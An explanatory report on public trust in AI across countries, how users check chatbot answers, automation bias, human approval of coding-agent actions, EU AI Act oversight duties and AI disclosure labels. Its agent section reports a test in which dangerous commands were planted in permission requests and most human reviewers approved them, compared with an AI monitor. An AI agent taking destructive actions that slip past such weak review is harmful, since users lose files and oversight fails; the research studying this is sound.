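Emerging economies have younger populations, and young adults tend to know more about AI and like it more. In the Pew survey, 68% of Greeks under 35 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 or over. In the younger group, 18% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 59% in the older group. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in trust in the Melbourne study remained after the team controlled for age.

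People in emerging economies may also trust AI more because they have heard less about its failures. Pew found a correlation of .81 between a country's GDP per head and the share of its people who had heard or read a lot about AI. That share was 53% in Japan and 47% in the United States, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Trust in AI, as measured by the Melbourne survey, tended to be higher in countries where fewer people had heard a lot about it, with a correlation of about −.8 across the 23 countries in both surveys.

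Lower knowledge of AI could help explain the higher trust in emerging economies, since Tully and colleagues found that people with lower scores on AI tests were usually more willing to use AI. But in many of the countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited about it than those who had heard less, which casts doubt on the idea that hearing about AI puts people off it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

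The content of the news may matter more than the amount. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles from 45 markets, partly to see where coverage and public opinion diverge. To test this explanation, researchers would have to show that coverage is more critical in countries with low trust and that people's trust changes after they read it. Critical coverage could just as well be a response to readers who were already worried.

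A simpler explanation for the correlation of −.8 may be who answered the survey. Where few people have heard of AI, those who answer an online survey about it are unusual.

### Whom the surveys reach

The Melbourne team's respondents came from online research panels. They were matched to the population by age, gender and region but weren't typical in other ways. Across all 47 countries, 51% had been to university. Ipsos says its samples in India, China, Brazil, Indonesia and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

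Pew used face-to-face interviews in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, and mostly telephone interviews elsewhere. Its results show how unusual the Melbourne survey's online respondents were. In the Melbourne survey, 92% of Indians said they intentionally used AI at least every few months. In Pew's survey, conducted at about the same time, only 46% of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI. Some people may use ChatGPT without knowing the term "artificial intelligence", but hardly enough to explain a 46-point gap. In Nigeria, 92% of respondents to the Melbourne survey said they used AI, while 61% of respondents to Pew's had heard of it.

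Controlling for age and education doesn't solve this problem. Researchers can then compare a 30-year-old graduate in Lagos with one in Leipzig, but only if both belong to a survey panel. A Nigerian farmer who has never been online isn't in the data, so no adjustment can show what she thinks. The graduate in Lagos also belongs to a much smaller elite than the one in Leipzig.

By a rough calculation, this could account for India's entire 35-point lead over the United States. Suppose the Indians in the Melbourne survey resembled the 46% of Indian adults who had heard of AI, and the rest of the population had no view of it. Since 76% of the Indian respondents were willing to trust AI, about 35% of all Indian adults would be (0.46 × 76). The same calculation for the United States, where 95% had heard of AI and 41% were willing to trust it, gives 39%. People who had never heard of AI might trust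 it once an interviewer explained it, so the Indian figure is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

Pew asked whether AI's growing use in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, though not whether they trusted AI itself. On average, 16% of people were more excited than concerned in both emerging and advanced economies. Slightly fewer people were more concerned than excited in emerging economies (32%) than in advanced ones (37%). The difference in enthusiasm almost disappears when the sample includes people who are offline.

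About a quarter of Indians gave Pew no answer, so how India compares with other countries depends on whether they are counted. Among all adults, 55% of Indians and 51% of Australians were at least as excited as they were concerned. Among those who answered, the figures were 74% and 51%. Indians with an opinion about AI are more positive than Australians, but many Indians have no opinion.

The World Risk Poll also includes people whom online panels miss. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes how interviewers follow a set route through a neighbourhood, stop at every third household and let a computer choose whom to interview. In 2025 they interviewed people face to face in 93 of 140 countries and territories. In China, however, the poll used an online panel that people had chosen to join.

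In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, a Lloyd's Register Foundation poll asked people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. People in some of the poorest regions were the most pessimistic.

| | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Eastern Asia** | 57% | 13% |
| **Northern and Western Europe** | 48% | 27% |
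| **Northern America** | 33% | 34% |
| **Southern Asia** | 31% | 36% |
| **Central and Western Africa** | 30% | 37% |
| **Eastern Africa** | 22% | 51% |

Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. In Southern Asia, only 31% of people had used the internet in the previous month, so an online survey there would have reached a small and unusually hopeful part of the population. IfM Engage's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* describes attitudes there as cautious and recommends the World Risk Poll as evidence, while Ipsos finds that most Indonesians are excited about AI.

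The poll is still an imperfect check on today's surveys. It described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, so respondents may have pictured something quite different from a chatbot. Expecting AI to help a country is also different from being willing to rely on it. In 2021, 67% of Finns and 62% of Japanese expected AI to mostly help, yet these countries had the lowest trust in the Melbourne survey three years later. Attitudes also changed in Japan, where the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024.

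Newer results from Gallup, which conducts the World Risk Poll, again show more worry in rich countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

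Gallup, however, asks about AI use and attitudes only if people say they have heard of AI, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Where fewer than half have heard of it, the results describe a minority of the population, even if interviewers visited a representative sample of homes.

Estimates of how many people use AI also differ from the online surveys. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes a Microsoft report on the use of generative AI in 147 economies. Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), show that 28.8% of working-age people used AI in the Global North (loosely, the richer countries), compared with 16.2% in the Global South, and that the gap had widened. The Melbourne survey found more users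 in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but the two comparisons cover different countries, since Microsoft included many poor ones that the Melbourne team didn't survey. Both found high use in the United Arab Emirates, which had the highest rate in Microsoft's data (70.1%), so high use there is not just a product of online panels.

### Agreeing with survey statements

Even a representative survey could exaggerate the difference if acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, is more common in some countries than in others. People may say yes to be polite to an interviewer or because they are answering quickly, and this would make them appear both knowledgeable and trusting even if they were neither.

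Researchers can detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by asking people whether they agree with a statement and with its opposite. If 80% agree that they understand AI well and 40% agree that they understand it poorly, the shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Researchers can also ask about an AI program that doesn't exist. If 30% of people in one country and 10% in another claim to know it, claims about real programs are probably more inflated in the first country. Invented items also detect people who want to seem well informed, so it helps to use both methods.

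Ipsos asked people whether AI made them excited and whether it made them nervous. The answers give only a rough idea of how much acquiescence could matter, because someone can easily feel both.

| | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| **Thailand** | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| **Malaysia** | 71% | 53% | +18 |
| **Singapore** | 61% | 58% | +3 |
| **New Zealand** | 40% | 65% | −25 |
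| **Australia** | 36% | 67% | −31 |

Most Indians agreed with each statement. Their agreement averaged 71% across the two, compared with 51.5% for Australians. If acquiescence caused this whole difference and raised both answers equally, it would account for 19.5 of the 43 points by which Indians were more excited, leaving 23.5. It probably explains less, because mixed feelings are common. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI made people hopeful or worried, one woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", according to Lau and Nugroho.

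The Melbourne results also suggest that acquiescence isn't the main cause. A general tendency to agree should have made people in emerging economies more likely to say they were worried about AI, but they were less likely to say so (56% against 64%). The gap between the groups was also no larger when people were asked whether they agreed that AI was trustworthy (17 points) than when they rated their willingness to trust it (18 points). Acquiescence may have added a few points to the largest gap in self-reported ability (23 points), which came from agreement with statements such as being able to use AI for daily tasks.

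A tendency to say yes is a bigger problem for the survey's factual check. People in emerging economies were more likely to say that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI (70%, against 61% in advanced economies). This seems to support their claim to know more, but "yes" was the right answer every time. Suppose that 40% of people in each group knew the answer. If half of the rest said yes in emerging economies and 35% did in advanced ones, the totals would still be 70% and 61%. The team could have tested for this by including a few technologies that don't use AI, such as a pocket calculator. People in emerging economies also used the three technologies more (88% against 74%), so they may have had more chance to learn about them.

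Ipsos's 2026 self-reports count against the idea that respondents in emerging economies are boastful. In the United States, 69% claimed a good understanding of AI but only 44% said they knew which products use it, so at least 25% claimed the general understanding without the specific knowledge. In India, the figures were 82% and 81%. Only 19% of Indian respondents didn't claim to know the products, so at most 19% can have had this mismatch, a smaller share than in the United States.

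As with Ipsos's overall figures, the mismatch doesn't show that Americans overrate their knowledge. The close match in India could mean that Indians judge their knowledge accurately, or that respondents there agree with every statement. Only a test of people's knowledge could separate these possibilities.

### Whether high trust is overconfidence

No suitable test seems to exist yet. The studies that compared people's self-ratings with their scores on AI tests took place in Germany, Taiwan and the United States, all advanced economies. The Melbourne check comes closest to a shared test, but it can't distinguish knowledge from a habit of answering yes. The 2029 round of PISA could provide better evidence because it will assess AI literacy in both groups of countries, although only among fifteen-year-olds.

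High trust in emerging economies is weak evidence of overconfidence unless people's knowledge is also tested. People there say they know more about AI, but this doesn't justify their trust, because self-ratings hardly predicted test scores in any country where researchers compared the two. But people can have good reasons to rely on AI without knowing how it works, and those in emerging economies don't seem to trust it blindly. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of people in China, 76% in Indonesia and 72% in Malaysia said they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, compared with 52% in Australia. The tendency to agree with survey statements could have raised these figures too, but they still suggest that many people in these countries know AI can be wrong.

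Low trust in rich countries isn't necessarily better calibrated. The Melbourne measure of trust covers sharing personal data as well as relying on answers, and people everywhere had more doubts about AI's safety and ethics than about its ability. In Finland, half saw AI as providing a helpful service, but only a third agreed that it was safe and secure to use. A Finn who withholds her medical records from a chatbot to protect her privacy may still believe it when it gives her the wrong dose of ibuprofen.

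Americans' caution doesn't seem to come from a better understanding of chatbots, either. In the Searchlight poll, nearly half thought chatbots look up their answers. Someone who distrusts AI because she expects it to take her job has a reason to be cautious, but that reason doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

Trust has also fallen as AI has spread. In the 17 countries the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In Brazil it fell from 67% to 53%. Gillespie and colleagues think people have learned more about AI's limits by using it. If so, trust may fall in other emerging economies too. But AI systems became considerably more accurate over those two years. Lower trust would be a sign of better judgement only if people had become more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones.

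How much trust is too much also depends on how well AI works for the people using it. If a chatbot answers nine out of ten health questions correctly in English but only six out of ten in Hausa, the same level of trust is less justified for a Nigerian using it in Hausa than for an American using it in English. To compare how well people's trust matches the chatbot's accuracy, researchers would need to give people in both countries correct and incorrect answers in their own languages and record which ones they accept. They would also need to recruit people who rarely go online, because they may soon use AI without having had much chance to learn where it fails.

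## How well users check AI output and approve its actions

Trusting AI too much matters most when the AI is wrong, because the user then has to stop the mistake. The man who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen has to notice that the answer needs checking, find out that it is wrong, and then not take the pill. Overconfidence can interfere with each step.

### The steps of a check

A user may see no need to check an answer if he thinks he would recognise a bad one. Using AI can strengthen that confidence. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly set up to answer some of the problems incorrectly. Consulting the chatbot made people more confident, even after errors. Agreement with the AI can also hide a mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample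 was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake.

Users who decide to check an AI's answer need either knowledge of the subject or a source. People who overrate what they know will rely on their own judgement when they should look the answer up. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first tried out 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, on 90 students. The students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, but their confidence averaged 64%. The researchers had looked for hard questions, which tend to produce overconfidence, so the gap may not hold for easier ones. But on these questions, students who checked a chatbot using their own judgement would have done no better than guessing. Chatbots also answer questions on every subject in the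 same assured voice, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that users can do little to judge an answer if they don't know how to verify claims in that field.

Acting on the result of a check takes effort and sometimes authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when doing so took extra work, and people who liked AI more also corrected fewer. An overconfident user may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or let an agent delete files because she assumes she can recover them.

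A user can do fairly well at each step of checking an AI's answers and still accept most of the wrong ones. Suppose she suspects 70% of the wrong answers she sees, can confirm 80% of those suspicions, and overrules the AI in 70% of the cases she confirms. She will reject only about 39% of the wrong answers (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7).

### When checking improves the result

Rejecting wrong answers helps only if the user doesn't reject too many right ones. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time. A user accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones, and she gets 60% of the cases she rejects right on her own. The share of final answers that are right is

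accuracy = *p* × *a* + [*p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*] × *s*

where *p* is how often the AI is right, *a* the share of its right answers that she accepts, *r* the share of its wrong answers that she rejects, and *s* how often she is right when she answers for herself. This gives 0.76 + (0.04 + 0.08) × 0.6, or 83.2%, so she and the AI do better together than the AI does alone.

A weaker checker accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones. With the same AI, his results are right only 77.6% of the time, so he would do better to accept everything. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers.

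| | AI alone gets right | Wrong answers the user fixes | Right answers the user spoils | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better checker, AI right 80% of the time** | 8,000 | 480 | 160 | 8,320 |
| **Weaker checker, AI right 80% of the time** | 8,000 | 240 | 480 | 7,760 |
| **Better checker, AI right 98% of the time** | 9,800 | 48 | 196 | 9,652 |

If the weaker checker believes he is as good as the better one, he will think he adds about three percentage points when he actually subtracts more than two.

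The last row shows that even a good checker can lower accuracy as AI improves. When the AI is right 98% of the time, she has few errors to catch but many right answers she might wrongly reject, and her checking lowers accuracy to about 96.5%. To keep it at 98%, she could reject only about one right answer in 80. Her checking raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 92% of the time. For the weaker checker, the limit is 67%.

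Both users may fix fewer errors than the table shows. The figures are based on the assumption that people do equally well on every question where they reject the AI's answer, but questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. With the 98% system, the better checker spoils 196 right answers to fix 48 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer from the AI does more than about four times as much harm as one of her own mistakes. If the AI's rare errors are dangerous drug doses and hers only send people to a pharmacist unnecessarily, she should keep checking. Checking is often even more worthwhile with agents. A user who stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder doesn't have to work out a right answer, and if she stops a harmless action by mistake, she usually loses only a little time.

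### Unchecked use at work

In the Melbourne survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure may make unchecked use sound more frequent than it is. When the team compared complacent use between groups of employees, it counted even people who said they did it "rarely", and the first figure may follow the same rule. The survey also can't show whether the people who skipped checks were the ones who made the mistakes.

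Training was associated with both better and worse habits. Employees who had received AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most or all of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The difference in complacent or inappropriate use remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI. The same person can do both, for instance by checking AI-generated figures carefully but sending AI-written emails without reading them. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained staff may trust AI more, or may feel that their understanding entitles them to decide how to use it.

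In the team's statistical model, self-reported AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical engagement. Greater trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement, even though people who trusted AI tended to use it slightly more. This fits the labelling experiment, in which people who liked AI corrected fewer of its mistakes.

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that AI could do the task, and more critical thinking when they were more confident that they could do it themselves. An accountant who knows she could prepare the accounts herself, for example, has a reason to look for errors and is able to find them. These were self-reports, so people may not have thought as hard as they said.

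Workers seem to notice that AI often fails. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports a survey of 2,037 US workers by WalkMe, which sells tools to help employees use software. In the survey, 90% said they were confident using AI, but only about a quarter said it worked on the first try. A worker who knows how to fix a bad first attempt can have good reason to be confident, though Lichtenberg presents the result as overconfidence. Failures that look like successes are more dangerous, and workers can't report the ones they miss.

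### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. It is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. For example, a chatbot user makes an error of commission by taking a dose that the chatbot got wrong, and an error of omission by overlooking a drug interaction that it didn't mention.

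Shaw and Nave's experiments measured errors of commission by giving 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the problems. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they scored 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

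Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own. According to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, much like the weaker checker in the example above. People probably consulted the chatbot when they were unsure, which made its errors harder for them to catch.

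The same results show why surrender can raise people's average scores. If the gains and losses stayed at 25 and 15 points, people would benefit on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time. They would gain about 17 points from one that was right 80% of the time (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 15). Someone who cares only about her average score on such problems has little reason to scrutinise each answer, but she needs to be more careful when a single wrong answer could do serious harm.

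In a study by Jones and colleagues, people who weren't told the correct answers didn't notice that an AI assistant was always wrong. Participants discussed five questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time (the helpful assistant), half the time, or never (the unhelpful one). When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

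The researchers instructed these assistants to argue for an assigned answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may give up its answer when the user objects. Participants also had only five conversations with the assistant, so they had little time to notice a pattern. But real users often lack feedback too. The man with the sore back may take the pill, feel fine and conclude that the chatbot was right, even if it failed to mention a risk that he was lucky to escape.

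Experts resist wrong advice better, but they still follow some of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their minds to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, so on balance the advice slightly lowered the number of correct assessments. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the experts must have followed a higher share of the wrong advice, because the total includes cases in which the AI was right.

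*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, which contradicts the idea that people simply do what AI tells them. But how often each error occurs also depends on how much of the advice is correct. If most of it is, people have more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

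The results vary too much for a single rate of automation bias to apply to all users. The tasks and the stakes for participants also varied. Knowledge of the subject probably helps, but *What's the Difference?* cites a study suggesting that wrong advice from a language model can sway even AI-literate users with medical training.

### Approving an agent's actions

Users of AI agents have to check proposed actions as well as answers. The best public data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before most actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

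A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the commands if 98% were harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Other figures are stronger evidence that people had tired of the requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

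Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice danger. During a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits an older explanation of automation bias, described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, that attributes the bias to how people divide their limited attention.

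Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The comparison probably makes human review look worse than it usually is. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database was deleted, and the test covered only one kind of agent. It also counted only dangerous commands, though a reviewer that blocks too many harmless ones can be useless in practice. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption, and it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.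 Still, given the 13.6% result, these biases would have to be very large for human review to be a reliable safeguard.

Developers also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

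Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step as beginners to letting the agent work and watching for trouble as experienced users. The change would be sensible if approving every command dulls people's attention, and a developer who has seen the agent fail many times may know when to step in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

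The data fit Anthropic's reading but don't establish it. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, but one who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected to the same number of actions as before. People also interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also didn't limit its analysis to people who stayed, so those who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start. To show that watching works, researchers would have to plant errors and count the ones that experienced users stop in time.

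Agents also become harder to oversee as they take on larger tasks. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's interface for software developers, but in 67% of those on complex tasks. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. A user who has stopped reading approval requests may approve these along with the rest.

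### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns most responsibility for oversight to organisations. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Three of its articles cover the knowledge people should have, the controls a system should offer, and the people who should use those controls.

In July 2026, lawmakers weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. An employer could probably comply by running a suitable course without testing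 what anyone had learned. If the course raised confidence faster than skill, the employer and staff might not find out.

Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* text also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police and border control.

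The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a recruiter who spots a bad ranking can't correct it if her manager insists on following the software. The article doesn't mention time, though one could argue that "support" includes it. Even a competent, well-trained reviewer may be unable to check anything with only a few seconds for each case.

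Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, argue that the Act's approach to automation bias focuses too much on providers and too little on the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They also doubt that regulators can enforce a duty to make people aware of it. The experiments support their concern, since knowing about the bias doesn't make a tired reviewer more attentive or show her which answer is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards based on research into how people work with AI, and they want both providers and deployers held accountable.

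The amendment also gave employers and providers more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission can limit some of these duties, including human oversight, for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard.

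The law places very few duties on people who use AI at home and gives them little help with checking its output. The amended AI Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. The man with the sore back breaks no rule if he believes the chatbot, but no employer has to train him, and the chatbot's maker has to meet the oversight requirements of Article 14 only if the chatbot counts as high-risk.

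### The case for relying on users

Defenders of user oversight can reply that many experiments test it under poor conditions. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies that looked for automation bias. Nine found it, but five of those had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts working on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also used such experts, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. The Anthropic test is open to a similar objection, since its testers had no stake in the outcome.

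Incentives and feedback also improve checking. Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that these participants were far more likely to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's paper draws a more cautious conclusion, because the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered participants' accuracy. The same participants received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Jones and colleagues varied only the feedback, and their results suggest that it can make a large difference by itself.

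This defence works best for professionals. A radiologist may later learn from a biopsy whether she was right to overrule the AI, and her reputation depends on the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or an old injury may care just as much but never reliably find out whether the answer was right. Experts' success on their own tasks is also weak evidence that a system can rely on everyone to check answers on every subject.

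Users can also contribute knowledge of what they want. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task instead of a request to run one command, users rejected 39% of the plans, so they evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. Users can judge a plan against their own goals, which they know best, but judging a single command may require technical knowledge, and the request may arrive when they are busy with something else. The woman whose agent asks to delete 400 duplicate files may not understand the command, but she knows which folder holds the only copies of her wedding photos.

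Anthropic found that its testers missed most dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who reviews only a few important actions will probably pay more attention to each. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so reducing the number of requests won't be enough to make human review reliable.

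## What disclosures do to trust and checking

People who use AI at home usually have nobody to train them or review their decisions, but they see notices. A chatbot may show "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and a photo on social media may be labelled "AI-generated". Notices cost little to add, and the public wants them. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 80% of people wanted disclosure of AI use. Angelo's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* reports that 86% of 9,869 adults surveyed in seven mostly Western countries said brands should disclose when they have created content with generative AI.

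A notice can help readers only if they know what to do with it, and what they need to know depends on what the notice is about.

| What the notice discloses | What readers need to know already | How overconfident readers may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI made or helped make this** | AI images can illustrate true claims, and real photos can illustrate false ones | They take the label as a verdict on truth, or ignore it because they think they can spot AI themselves |
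| **This system can be wrong** | Which answers are risky, and where to check them | They assume they would notice a mistake |
| **An advertiser influences these answers** | What an independent answer might have said | They assume they can see through advertising |

The last column is partly conjecture, because most experiments on notices haven't compared people who overrate their knowledge of AI with people who don't.

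### People who admit to using AI

Some notices concern a person's work, as when a designer tells a client that AI helped to draw a logo. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann tested how this affects trust in the person who discloses it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell less, but still fell, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

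These experiments measured what people thought of someone, not how carefully they checked that person's work. A client who trusts her lawyer less may read the contract more closely, or she may feel uneasy and sign it anyway. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty mainly to legitimacy, meaning whether people see using AI as a proper way to do the job. A client could object to AI on those grounds even if the contract had no mistakes.

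The public's demand for disclosure is consistent with this result, since people may want to know about AI use so that they can discount the work. But the penalty gives people who use AI a reason to keep quiet. Silence is also risky, because trust falls further when a third party exposes the use of AI than when people disclose it themselves. If a designer would lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed, she would lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. The penalty may shrink as AI becomes more common, although this is unclear, according to an account of the research published by the University of Arizona.

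### Labels on text and images

People may treat an AI label on an article or image as a sign that the content is false, even though the label is only meant to tell them its origin. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a random sample of UK adults. Half of them saw a text with an AI label, and half saw the same text without one. The label made people think the text was less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Because the text was identical, the lower ratings were not a sign of better judgement.

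Researchers need to show people both true and false claims to find out whether labels help them tell the two apart. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares each group that saw labels with the group that saw none.

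| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated image** | Believed less often | Believed less often |
| **Human-made image** | No clear difference | Believed more often |

Labels helped people slightly in rejecting false claims that had AI images. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But labels also led people to doubt more of the true claims with AI images and believe more of the false claims with real photos.

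Höltervennhoff and colleagues also calculated how well people could tell true claims from false ones, regardless of how sceptical they were in general. The measure is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true claims that a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims that he believes, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell the difference scores 0. The average was .47 without labels and .41 with them. For a person who leans neither towards belief nor towards doubt, these scores correspond to judging about 59% and 58% of claims correctly. The difference barely reached statistical significance, so the safest conclusion is that labels did not make people better judges. They didn't change people's confidence in their answers either.

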